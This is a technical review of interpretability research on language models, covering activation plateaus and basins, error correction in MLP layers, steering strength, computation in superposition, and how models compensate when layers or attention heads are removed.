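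The evidence for this conclusion is weak. It comes from three hand-picked pairs of each kind, and the two kinds differed less in larger Qwen2 models. Dividing by $d(1)$ also removes information about the total distance the output moved. A straight curve could therefore reflect a small change between two prompts in one region or a large, steady change with no regions.

They have much more data on the sharpness of the borders. They tested OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion on 1,000 pairs of unrelated extracts from English books. The steepest part of the curve was typically steeper in larger models. In untrained OLMo models the curves were close to straight, and they became sharper during training. The sharpening levelled off earlier in the 1B model than in the 7B model.

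Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma. The Gemma result may depend on the model version or the method, because Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B when they rotated activations.

### Plateaus come from the MLP blocks

In 2025, researchers traced plateaus through the 36 layers of GPT-2 Large. They used pairs of texts that differed only in the last token, moved that token's activation step by step from one version to the other, and recorded the activations at every later layer. The plateaus became flatter and the jump between them sharper with each layer. Over the same number of layers, early layers sharpened the jump more than late ones.

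A weak effect in each layer is enough to produce a sharp border. Suppose that each layer moves a point from a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from $A$ to $B$ to a fraction $3\alpha^2 - 2\alpha^3$, which is a mild S-shaped curve. A point 30% of the way along moves to 22%, then 12%, 4% and 0.5%. A point 60% of the way along reaches 90% after the same four layers. Between $A$ and $B$, only the midpoint stays where it is.

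To find out which part of the layer does this, the researchers froze the attention outputs at their average over all the steps along the path. This hardly changed the curves, but freezing the MLP outputs in the same way removed the plateaus.

The experiment gave attention limited scope to produce plateaus, because only the last token's activation changed and the information available to the heads from earlier tokens stayed the same. Attention could produce plateaus in principle, since the softmax keeps a head's attention weight close to 0 or 1 over a wide range of scores, and it may matter more when a disturbance affects many tokens. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, likewise attribute the effect mainly to MLP blocks, based partly on their own observations of newer models.

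Plateaus also appeared in a version of GPT-2 Large without LayerNorm, the step that rescales each vector before it enters an attention or MLP block. The curves were almost identical to those of the original model. However, its developers made this version by fine-tuning the original, so its MLP blocks may have learned to do what LayerNorm did.

The plateaus end where the MLP blocks are most sensitive, as measured by how much each block's output changes for a tiny change in its input. This sensitivity was low around the two real activations and peaked at the border, where more neurons also switched on or off.

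### Activations built from SAE features

If plateaus protect individual features from interference, they should surround any activation made of a few genuine features. Giglemiani and colleagues tested this prediction in GPT-2 small. A typical activation in that model had about 21 active SAE features, and the strongest accounted for roughly half of the total strength.

They built artificial activations in two main ways. The simpler method replaced each active feature with another that is active about equally often, keeping the original feature's strength. The second method also tried to reproduce the angles between the strongest feature and the others. They then pushed 1,000 activations of each type towards random vectors and noted when the final layer's activation had moved by a fixed distance.

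Real activations had the flattest plateaus. Artificial activations from the second recipe had surroundings no flatter than those of matched random vectors, and those from the simpler recipe had the steepest surroundings. SAE reconstructions of real activations kept their plateaus, so the SAE's inaccuracy doesn't explain the difference. The artificial activations lacked the right combination of features.

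The second recipe came closer to matching real activations in a different test, which used the artificial activations as the destination instead of the starting point. The output changed fastest after 41 steps toward a real activation, 43 toward one from the second recipe, 50 toward one from the simpler recipe and 52 toward a random vector. The direction of each push was calculated by subtracting the original activation, so Lee and Heimersheim's criticism applies here too. An artificial activation can evidently affect the model much as a real one does without being as resistant to noise.

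### Why would a model have plateaus?

The SAE result fits poorly with the idea that plateaus come from correcting interference. That idea could still be right if SAE features differ from the features the model uses, or if the thresholds depend on which features normally occur together. But the result fits better with a second explanation, that later layers pull activations back to the region where real ones lie. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim mention this possibility and note that it would not require fixed feature directions.

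Finlayson and colleagues collected evidence for it in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They compared real activations with random vectors of the same mean and covariance, in most cases after removing all earlier text except the start-of-text marker. Real activations usually grew a little longer in each layer, while many of the random vectors shrank. In the layer where growth best separated the two, the real activation grew more than the random vector in 98% of pairs for Llama, more than 99% for OLMo and 97% for Qwen. In some of the first or last layers, growth distinguished them little better than guessing.

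As the random vectors passed through more layers, their growth approached that of real activations. Finlayson and colleagues infer that the model had moved them into more natural regions. However, a vector could grow at the normal rate without otherwise resembling a real activation.

They also rotated one activation into another and measured how fast the output moved per degree of rotation. Two real activations usually sat in separate basins, where the output moved slowly, with a stretch of fast movement between them that they call a barrier. Most pairs of random vectors shared one basin. The barriers appeared only over several layers. Across a single layer, the output moved about equally fast around real and random vectors, which is consistent with the gradual sharpening in GPT-2 Large.

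Correcting an error means recovering the original message, which takes more than returning an activation to a natural region. A receiver of the repetition code turns 010 into 000 because the sender probably meant 000, but a random vector has no original message to recover. A model could turn every damaged activation into a plausible one and still predict the wrong word. To show correction, an experiment has to start from a real activation and check that the original prediction returns, as Heimersheim and Mendel's did.

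A third explanation doesn't rely on superposition. To predict familiar text well, a model usually has to make much the same prediction for texts that differ slightly. For example, the same exam question with two different sets of worked examples should lead to the same answer, although the activations differ slightly. Training therefore favours a weak response to small changes around real activations, but not around vectors that no text produces. This would explain why plateaus are absent in untrained models and around random vectors.

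The need to predict well explains why training would create plateaus, but not how the layers produce them. Some mechanism has to dampen disturbances, and neurons with thresholds could do this whether a disturbance comes from interference between features or from a change of wording. One could test whether interference matters by comparing small networks trained on the same task, some with enough dimensions for every feature and some without. If the plateaus were equally wide in both kinds, they would not require superposition.

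### What plateaus imply for steering

Researchers often steer a model by adding a vector $v$ to its activations, $x + \alpha v$, where $v$ represents a concept and $\alpha$ sets the strength. They commonly calculate $v$ as the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. If real activations lie on plateaus, a weak push should do almost nothing, and a slightly stronger one might change the behaviour suddenly. A failed attempt at low strength would then be poor evidence that the model doesn't use the direction. No single strength would suit every direction either. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that sensitivity, measured by KL divergence, differed by up to 70-fold between directions.

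But a weak response at low strength does not prove a plateau. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed a model with no layers between the steered activation and the output matrix, so nothing could correct the push. The probability of the target concept still followed an S-shaped curve. In a simplified case, suppose the concept starts with a probability of 1% and each unit of strength adds 1 to its log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$. The probability is then 7% at a strength of 2, 50% at 4.6 and 92% at 7. Each unit of strength changes the log-odds by the same amount, so the slow start comes from the softmax alone.

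Counting how often a concept appears in generated text can hide early changes, because a token may become ten times as likely and still be too rare to appear. Differences between scores are more informative because, without correction, they change linearly. Janiak and colleagues plotted such a difference for their three dissimilar pairs and found the same jump as in the activations, so the softmax can't be the cause in those cases.

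Many newer models may also resist steering in another way. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that a layer's addition to the residual stream partly reverses the previous layer's in five of seven model families (average cosine similarity about −0.2). When they doubled one layer's contribution in Llama 3.1 8B, the next layer opposed it more strongly, but with larger increases its capacity to correct began to weaken. They suggest, without having tested it directly, that steering has to exceed this capacity, which might explain why some researchers had to amplify a feature to ten times its highest normal value. GPT-2 has plateaus but no such reversal between neighbouring layers, so plateaus don't require it.

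Finlayson and colleagues used the basins to choose the steering strength. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, they moved the activation at the first token of a reply into a basin associated with refusal, and the model refused to explain why the sky is blue. In Llama 3.1 8B, they steered English text towards Chinese and set the strength separately for each token, so that each token's activation landed at the slowest point of the neighbouring basin. The table shows how often the most likely next token was Chinese, on 10,000 tokens from each source.

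| How the strength was chosen | Wikipedia | Other web text |
|---|---|---|
| Plain difference between the two averages | 59.2% | 58.6% |
| One strength, tuned on Wikipedia | 68.1% | 74.8% |
| Separate strength for each token, from the basins | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| Best possible strength for each token | 79.1% | 82.4% |

On the other web text, the share of clearly non-Chinese tokens was also lower with the basins (6.6%) than with the tuned strength (8.2%). All these improvements were statistically significant, and the basin method needed almost no tuning. But on Wikipedia it closed only 9% of the gap between the tuned strength and the best possible strength, and on the other text it closed 41%. The basins contain some information about how far to push, but the slowest point is often not the best place to stop.

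## A test for error correction along feature directions

A model can dampen small disturbances without using superposition, so plateaus alone provide little evidence about features. The theory of computation in superposition predicts, more specifically, that a model should react more to a push along one feature than to an equally large push spread over several. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this in six language models in June 2026 and found a small but consistent effect.

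### Computing with more features than neurons

A language model has to combine features as well as store them, for example to recognise that a text is both in French and about cooking. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) works out how many neurons this takes. In its main example, a layer receives $m$ features, each on (1) or off (0), and must compute the AND of every pair, which is 1 only when both features are on.

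One neuron can compute the AND of two features, because $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ is 1 when both are on and 0 otherwise. Computing the AND of every pair of 1,000 features this way takes 499,500 neurons. If only a few features are ever on together, a layer can use far fewer. Each neuron connects to a random selection of features and outputs the number of them that are on, minus 1, or zero if none are on. To compute the AND of features A and B, the next layer averages the outputs of the neurons that connect to both.

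Suppose the layer has 10,000 neurons and each connects to a random 5% of the 1,000 features. About 25 neurons then connect to both A and B. If only A and B are on, all 25 output 1, so their average is 1. If A and C are on instead, the correct answer is 0, but about 5% of the 25 neurons also connect to C and still output 1, so the average is about 0.05. This interference grows with the number of active features. When A and B are off but 20 other features are on, the average rises to about 0.36.

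Hänni and colleagues proved that for a fixed number of active features and a fixed error, the number of neurons needed grows only as a power of $\log m$. It grows roughly as $\sqrt m$ if the input features are also in superposition. These results describe very large networks. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that the formula contains the eighth power of the logarithm, which is about 25 billion for a million features. The formula also divides by the square of the permitted error. Taken literally, it would require 2.5 trillion neurons for an error of 0.1, five times as many as using one neuron for each pair of features.

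A probe can also detect the AND of any two features in a wide enough layer with random weights. A probe that detects "French and about cooking" in a model's activations may therefore be picking up a combination that no later layer uses.

### How interference builds up

Better-placed feature directions can't remove the interference. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, give the minimum for a linear readout. If $m$ features share $d$ dimensions and each readout gives 1 for its own feature, the mean squared false signal from another feature is at least

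$$\frac{m-d}{d\,(m-1)}.$$

With 100,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the typical false signal is 0.03. If 20 features are active and their false signals have random signs, the total is about 0.14. Random directions came within 0.05% of the minimum in all seven of Borobia and colleagues' tests, so a better arrangement would barely reduce the false signal on average. The network needs a nonlinear step to remove the remaining false signal.

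Without such a step, each layer computes with slightly wrong values and adds its own interference. If every layer doubled the error, an initial error of 0.01 would grow to 0.64 after six layers, too large to distinguish on from off. The on and off values also need to be more than barely separable. Hänni and colleagues show that when the gap between them can be arbitrarily small, in some cases no MLP layer can make the AND of two features separable.

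Their solution is to put a correcting layer after each computing layer. It assigns every feature a small random set of neurons, each with a weight of +1 or −1. The layer reads all the features, adds up the weights of those that are on, and rounds each neuron to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2. The rounding function is a staircase, and one of its steps is

$$3\,\text{ReLU}(x - \tfrac13) - 3\,\text{ReLU}(x - \tfrac23),$$

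which is 0 below 1/3 and 1 above 2/3. A neuron that should be at 0 but has drifted to 0.2 returns to 0, and one that has drifted from 1 to 1.2 returns to 1.

The correction works only if few features are active. In a layer of 10,000 neurons where each feature uses about 50, three out of four active features will almost never share a neuron. With 100 active features, about 140 neurons receive input from three or more. If the features' weights at one of these neurons add up to more than 2, the staircase cuts off the excess and creates a new error.

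There is also a limit on the total number of features. When few are active, each neuron collects the readings of about $m/\sqrt d$ features. Each reading is wrong by about $1/\sqrt d$ and has a random sign, so the total error is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sqrt{\frac{m}{\sqrt d}} = \frac{\sqrt m}{d^{3/4}}.$$

This stays small only while $m$ is below about $d^{3/2}$, which is a million features for a width of 10,000 if we ignore constants and logarithms. Within that limit, Hänni and colleagues argue that a network can imitate a deep logic circuit on almost all sparse inputs, using two layers for each layer of the circuit. Shi and colleagues note that this argument is a proof sketch with supporting material in draft form. The argument also shows only that correction is sufficient, not that it is necessary. Hänni and colleagues' single-layer construction handles shallow circuits without a correcting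 layer.

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves a limit on such savings. Storing $m$ features can take as few as about $\log m$ neurons, but computing them takes at least about $\sqrt{m \log m}$. The proof counts the bits that the weights must hold. If one network design must be able to deliver $m$ results in any order, its weights must specify one of $m!$ orders, which takes roughly $m\log_2 m$ bits. A layer of $n$ neurons has about $n^2$ weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, $n$ neurons can compute at most about $n^2/\log n$ features. The limit applies to designs flexible enough for every task in such a family, and a network built for one fixed task may need fewer neurons.

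### Small networks trained to compute in superposition

These constructions show what a network's weights could do, but not whether training produces such weights. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a network with 50 neurons to output the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, about two of which were active at a time. Braun and colleagues had trained an earlier version of this network that did better than computing 50 outputs and ignoring the rest. Bhagat and colleagues then traced that advantage to a side connection that mixed the inputs linearly into the target. Without the side connection, a network trained on the usual squared error computed half of the outputs and ignored the other half.

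The result changed when training penalised the fourth power of the error. Errors of 1 and 0 give a total squared error of 1, and two errors of 0.7 give 0.98. With fourth powers, the totals are 1 and 0.48, so spreading the error roughly halves the loss. The network then computed all 100 outputs about equally well, and its loss was 28 times lower than that of the half-and-half strategy. Each feature used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. To test this code, the researchers moved one feature's activity onto the neurons of another feature with equally many neurons. The strongest output switched to the second feature every time.

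Borobia and colleagues found the same contrast in their own 400 small networks. Training on fourth powers brought interference to within 0.02% of the minimum, while training on squared error left it at 19 to 32 times the minimum. Language models train on neither loss, so it is unclear which networks they resemble. The 50-neuron network also has only one layer, so errors can't accumulate. It limits interference by making all its outputs somewhat too small. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim leave open whether deeper networks would learn anything like the correcting layers.

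### Measuring the response to a mixture

A layer that corrects errors should be more sensitive to a push along a feature direction than to an equally large push between features. Suppose it removes any component smaller than 1/3 along a feature. A push of length 0.4 along one feature then remains. A push of the same length halfway between two perpendicular features has a component of $0.4/\sqrt2 \approx 0.28$ along each, so the layer removes both components. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call this property feature-specific error correction.

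To test for error correction in Gemma-2-9B, the researchers took 30 web texts of five tokens each and rotated the last token's activation at layer 2 towards a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed. They measured the response as how far the activation in the second-to-last layer moved. For each pair of directions, they found the largest median response that each direction could produce alone, then set the threshold at half of the smaller value so that both directions could reach it. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which the median response exceeds this threshold.

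They model the response to a push $v$ as

$$R(v) = F\Big(\sum_i w_i\,\lvert f_i \cdot v\rvert^{p}\Big),$$

where $f_i$ is a feature direction of length 1, $w_i$ is its sensitivity, and $F$ converts the sum into a distance. The exponent $p$ determines how much the model favours concentrated pushes. Let $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ be the plateau-breaking angles of two perpendicular directions, and let $\varphi$ set the mixture, from 0° for only the first to 90° for only the second. If the other features contribute little, the angle $\alpha$ at which the mixture breaks the plateau satisfies

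$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p = 1.$$

For $p = 2$ this curve is an ellipse, and for larger $p$ it bulges towards a rectangle. For two equally sensitive directions and an even mixture, it gives

$$\frac{\sin\alpha}{\sin\alpha_1} = 2^{\frac12 - \frac1p}.$$

With $p = 2$, the even mixture needs the same push as a pure direction. It needs about 6% more with $p = 2.4$, 12% more with $p = 3$, and at most 41% more with any exponent. If the plateau ends at 30° for the pure directions, it ends at 32° for the mixture with $p = 2.4$ and at 34° with $p = 3$.

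### Why an exponent of 2 is not enough

With $p = 2$, the sum in the response model becomes a quadratic form $v^\top A v$, where $A$ has at most as many nonzero eigenvalues as the space has dimensions. Suppose the three features that share two dimensions in a triangle are equally sensitive. The squares of a push's components along them then add up to 1.5 times its squared length, whatever its direction, so the model would respond no more to a feature than to any direction in between. The same happens in larger spaces when the features fill the space evenly, because their average sensitivity then equals the average over all directions.

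Even without superposition, a quadratic response can't be more sensitive along every feature than along every mixture of features. When two perpendicular features differ in sensitivity, any mixture of them has a sensitivity between the two, which is higher than that of the less sensitive feature. When the two are equally sensitive, all their mixtures have that same sensitivity.

An exponent above 2 removes this obstacle but does not guarantee that features stand out. Take the triangle, with arrows at twelve, four and eight o'clock, and set $p = 3$. A push towards twelve gives a sum of 1.25, while a push towards one o'clock, which is not a feature, gives 1.30. The push towards the feature gives the larger sum only when $p$ is above 4. Features in a language model should overlap much less than these three, but there may be many more of them.

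The number of features matters because the fitted curve leaves out all but two. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim justify leaving out the others because a push overlaps only slightly with each one, but thousands of small overlaps can add up. Suppose a space of 4,096 dimensions holds equally sensitive features in random directions, as many as the $d^{3/2}$ limit allows (about 262,000). With $p = 2.3$, a push of length 1 along one feature contributes 1 to the sum through that feature and about 21 through all the others. A push along an even mixture of two features would then need to be only 0.2% longer to produce the same sum, compared with 4.6% if no other features existed. A measured exponent of 2.3 therefore suggests that the true exponent is higher, that far fewer features share the space, or that the formula fails when many features contribute.

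### Results in six language models

The researchers compared three kinds of candidate features with three kinds of control. The contrastive directions were steering vectors for 33 concepts, including gender, wealth, ten natural languages and nine programming languages, which they calculated from matched prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The SAE directions were the 33 most active features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The third kind came from MELBO, a method that searches for directions that change later activations as much as possible.

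The controls were principal components, uniformly random directions, and random differences. Random differences, each the average of 30 differences between unrelated activations, are the strictest control because they have the statistics of real activations but represent no concept. The last column below shows the result of applying the formula for an even mixture to the mean exponent.

| Directions | Mean $p$ (95% interval) | Median $p$ | Extra push for an even mixture |
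|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 (2.29 to 2.62) | 2.30 | 6.2% |
| SAE features | 2.28 (2.14 to 2.47) | 2.19 | 4.3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 (2.01 to 2.42) | 2.16 | 3.3% |
| Random differences | 2.05 (2.00 to 2.10) | 2.02 | 0.8% |
| Principal components | 2.03 (1.94 to 2.12) | 1.97 | 0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 (2.00 to 2.07) | 2.02 | 0.5% |

The contrastive and SAE directions clearly differ from the controls. The evidence from MELBO is weaker because its interval starts at 2.01 and overlaps with those of all three controls. MELBO also selects directions for their strong effect on later activations, which the test measures, so its result is less independent. For the contrastive directions, some pairs with unusually large exponents raise the mean above the median, so the typical pair needs about 4.6% more push rather than 6.2%.

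The curve fitted the measurements well. For wealth and gender, the fitted exponent was 2.40, and the measured points were on average 1.2% from the curve. Mixing these two directions also had a sensible effect on the text. When pushed towards both poverty and femininity, the model continued a neutral sentence with a story about a homeless woman.

When the researchers gradually rotated 40 of the contrastive pairs towards random directions, the median exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0. This makes it unlikely that the fitting procedure itself produces values above 2.

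The contrastive result also held in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. Across these models and the other variations they tried, the mean stayed between 2.24 and 2.63. They reported these checks only for contrastive directions, so we don't know whether the controls stay near 2 in the other five models.

### The threshold and the layer

The choice of threshold could have influenced the result. The researchers first used a single threshold for all directions, but some directions never reached it and others passed it after a tiny rotation, so they switched to a separate threshold for each pair. If the response model is right, the exponent should be the same at any threshold, because $F$ affects pure and mixed pushes alike. Halving or doubling the threshold left the mean above 2.

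However, even the halved threshold is a quarter of the largest response the weaker direction can produce, so the model has already begun to react strongly at that point. Correcting interference means suppressing disturbances too small to cause such a reaction. The exponent describes the shape of the plateau's edge and does not measure how well the model removes small errors inside it.

Pushing at layer 2 makes sense because nearly all the model's layers can still respond. But activations there have had little processing, and the texts had only five tokens, so the test may mostly involve simple properties of words. Pushing at layers 5, 10 and 20 also gave exponents above 2, as did measuring the response with KL divergence, so the result does not depend on the earliest layers or on one measure of distance.

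### A toy network with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tried their method on a network whose features they knew. Vaintrob (2026) introduced this network in *A tale of three theories* to test whether training would produce a way to control interference. The input is a long list of zeros except for two or three ones, plus a little noise, and the network has to remove the noise. It has fewer neurons than the list has entries, so the features must share neurons.

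The neurons apply $\tanh^3$, which turns an input of 1 into 0.44 and 0.1 into 0.001, so small disturbances almost vanish. Vaintrob also changed the loss, because with ordinary squared error the network can do well by outputting zero everywhere. After training, the input weights clustered around three values, one near zero and one on either side. This resembles the code of −1, 0 and +1 that Hänni and colleagues designed by hand.

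Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used random weights of −1, 0 and +1 in their version instead of training it, and tuned only the overall scale of the input and output. With 1,024 neurons and 4,096 to 16,384 features, the exponent along true features was between 3 and 3.4, and it was highest in the network with the most features. It fell towards 2 as they rotated the directions away from the features. At a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the true features (an angle of 37°), it was between 2.3 and 2.6.

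They infer that the values near 2.3 in language models are probably a lower bound, since contrastive directions only approximate the real features. Such misalignment would lower the exponent, but the toy network doesn't show by how much. Its high exponent depends on an activation function designed to suppress small inputs, and language models use different functions. The experiment does show that the method detects error correction built into a network.

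The toy network also tests the response model. With 8,192 features, the plateau ended at a push length of 4.1 to 4.3 along single features, 4.7 along an even mixture of two, and 5.9 along random directions. With the exponent fitted to pairs, 2.91, the formula predicts that a random push, which spreads over all 8,192 features, must be about 3.5 times as long as a single-feature push to end the plateau. The actual factor was 1.4. The formula therefore describes pairs well but greatly overstates how much the network resists a disturbance spread over thousands of features, which is how interference is spread in a real model.

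### What else could raise the exponent

An exponent above 2 could have causes other than superposition. For example, a network with a separate dimension and threshold for each feature would also react more to a pure push than to a mixture. The results rule out a purely quadratic response along the directions tested. To show that the model has more favoured directions than dimensions, researchers would have to test far more than the 33 contrastive directions and 33 SAE features in this experiment, because the space has thousands of dimensions.

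Plateaus could also come from general robustness or from a pull back towards real activations. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim reply that the model still treats the candidate features differently from the controls, whatever causes the plateaus.

That reply is fair, but a direction can be special without being a feature that the model corrects. Suppose real activations form separate clusters for English text, Chinese text and Python code, each with its own plateau. A push from English towards Chinese soon reaches the Chinese plateau. A push in a direction halfway between Chinese and Python may lead into an empty region and have to go further before the output changes. The exponent would then exceed 2 because of where the clusters lie, even if no layer corrected individual features. Random differences don't control for this, since an average of 30 unrelated differences points towards no particular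 cluster. The SAE result is harder to explain this way, because an SAE feature need not point towards a separate cluster of texts.

A high exponent also does not identify a feature by itself. The researchers had hoped to find new features without labelled examples by searching for directions with the highest exponents. In preliminary experiments, not reported in detail, they found directions with high exponents that did not otherwise behave like features. They now consider an exponent above 2 necessary but not sufficient. Even the claim that it is necessary depends on the theory being right about language models. Hänni and colleagues' model assumes that features are either on or off and that few are on at once, but they say that real features may be neither binary nor sparse. Rounding would destroy the information in a graded feature, such as how formal a text is.

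A more direct test would be to spread a push of fixed length over more and more SAE features. If the pair formula holds with the measured exponent of 2.28, a push spread evenly over 100 perpendicular, equally sensitive features should have to be 33% longer than a push along one feature to have the same effect. A much smaller increase would mean that the model does little to remove widely spread interference, as in the toy network. The test would also have to use features that occur together in real text, since activations built from unsuitable combinations had weaker plateaus in GPT-2.

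## Removing layers and heads, and how the rest compensates

Removing a whole layer or attention head is the nearest equivalent of a lesion study in neuroscience. It is a much cruder disturbance than a push along one feature direction, which leaves every part of the model in place. Many parts of a language model can be removed without breaking it, in some cases only because other parts compensate for the loss.

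### Deleting and swapping layers

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so a model still runs when one is missing. The later layers receive a sum with one term fewer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) tested this by deleting single layers from a transformer, following a 2016 experiment by Veit and colleagues on image networks. Only the first layer was crucial, and deleting any other barely raised perplexity.

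Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, extended the test to GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also swapped neighbouring layers, for example running layer 11 before layer 10. Without retraining, the altered models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token.

The first and last layers were the exception. Deleting the first layer made every model spread its probability over so many tokens that its predictions were useless. Swapping the last two layers did similar harm in some models, though not in GPT-2. Swapping two middle layers did less damage than deleting one.

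A short calculation suggests why swaps are milder. Let two neighbouring layers add $a(x)$ and $b(x)$ to a stream $x$. The normal order gives $x + a(x) + b(x + a(x))$, and the reverse order gives $x + b(x) + a(x + b(x))$. If the additions are small, the two results differ by about

$$J_b\,a(x) - J_a\,b(x),$$

where the matrices $J_a$ and $J_b$ describe how each layer's output responds to a small change in its input. A swap therefore matters only to the extent that the layers respond to each other's additions, while a deletion loses everything the layer would have added.

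Accuracy on single tokens can make the damage look smaller than it is. If a damaged model picks the same token as the intact one 95% of the time, and the differences are independent, it reproduces a 20-token answer exactly 36% of the time and a 100-token answer 0.6% of the time. Many of the changes will be harmless, such as replacing one word with a synonym, but others, such as a wrong digit in a calculation, will matter. Lad and colleagues also used three benchmarks, HellaSwag, ARC-Easy and LAMBADA, and found the same pattern across layers. These benchmarks require the model to choose between short answers or predict a single missing word, so none tests a long chain of reasoning.

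### Four proposed stages

To explain why the ends are fragile and the middle is not, Lad and colleagues propose that a model works in four stages.

| Stage | Proposed work | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization (first layers) | Joins fragments into words and names | Heads attend mostly to the last few tokens |
| Feature engineering (up to about the middle) | Builds features of meaning | A linear probe for the sense of an ambiguous word does best in the middle layers |
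| Prediction ensembling (second half) | Turns features into candidates for the next token | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear near the midpoint and are most common at about 85% of the depth |
| Residual sharpening (last layers) | Removes unlikely candidates | Neurons that suppress tokens become more common than those that promote them |

"The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs: Stages of Inference?" treats the first layer as an extension of the token vectors, so deleting it gives every later layer unfamiliar input. In ensembling, many neurons contribute to one prediction. In GPT-2 XL, for example, a probe that read several neurons promoting "-ing" tokens predicted whether the next token would end in "-ing" better than a probe that read any one of them. If many parts support the same prediction, the model can lose one of them with little effect on that prediction.

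Most of this evidence comes from observing intact models and shows where certain kinds of neurons and information occur. The last stage also has some experimental support, since running a block of late layers twice made the predictions more certain, as we would expect if those layers sharpen the output. The boundaries between the stages are approximate, and one layer may take part in several.

### When the loss is smaller than the contribution

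In 2022, researchers studying GPT-2 small found that when they deleted the heads that did a particular job, other heads took over. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured this kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed 1,209 factual statements, such as statements about which sport a named athlete plays.

The experimenters compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the predicted token's score, or logit. The total effect is how much that logit changes when they replace the layer's output with its output on other prompts. In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because later layers also lose an input they may need.

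When researchers removed attention layer 18, for instance, attention layer 20 contributed more. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLP blocks, which lowered the logit of the most likely token in the intact model, lowered it less after the attention layer that promoted that token was removed. In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

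The researchers who discovered backup heads suspected that dropout caused them, but this 7-billion-parameter model was trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues speculated that ordinary training occasionally breaks parts of a network and so favours backups, but they did not test this.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) studied single heads on ordinary text rather than whole layers on factual statements. It defines self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3. Self-repair occurred in models of several families and sizes, but it was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token. For some tokens, the model did better without the head.

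### Rescaling and erasure

Part of the repair is a side effect of normalisation. Before the output matrix, the final LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, because the head's output tends to point the same way as the rest. LayerNorm then divides by a smaller number $S'$, which scales up everything that remains. If no other part changes its output, Rushing and Nanda show that

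$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

where DE is the head's direct effect. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, of which the head contributes 0.5, and $S$ is 2% larger than $S'$. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21.

Averaged over many heads, this rescaling made up for roughly 30% of the direct effect. It scales up the remaining evidence for every candidate by the same factor, so the prediction becomes more confident without recovering the information the head supplied. Zeroing a head's output exaggerates the effect compared with substituting its output from another text. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, zeroing shortened the residual stream on all the tokens where the head had mattered most, while substitution shortened it on 91% of them.

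Another part of the repair comes from neurons that normally cancel some of the head's effect. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the pair contributes 0.3. Removing the head also removes that subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. A few neurons often account for much of this repair. In Llama-7B, one of the last MLP block's 11,008 neurons made up for 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases studied. The neurons involved differed between texts, and Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clean explanation.

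### Dormant backups or standing counterweights

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied the backup heads using the task that had revealed them. GPT-2 small has to continue a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three heads do much of the name copying. In the intact model, the logit for "Mary" exceeds the one for "John" by 2.57, and deleting all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28. Deleting them together with eight known backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate deletions combined.

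A backup head may act only when the main head fails, so deleting it from the intact model changes nothing, just as deleting an irrelevant head changes nothing. Gong and colleagues prove that the two kinds of head can have the same activations, gradients and single-deletion effects. They therefore measure the effect of deleting each head twice, with the main heads present and with them removed, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. This takes about 2,000 runs for 1,000 candidates, far fewer than deleting every pair, but it requires knowing the main heads in advance.

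In this ranking, a known backup came ahead of a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% when the researchers ranked heads by deleting them one at a time. The figure fell to 40% when they removed other sets of three heads, which did about as much damage as removing the main ones. The method was therefore responding to the loss of the main heads in particular, not to damage in general.

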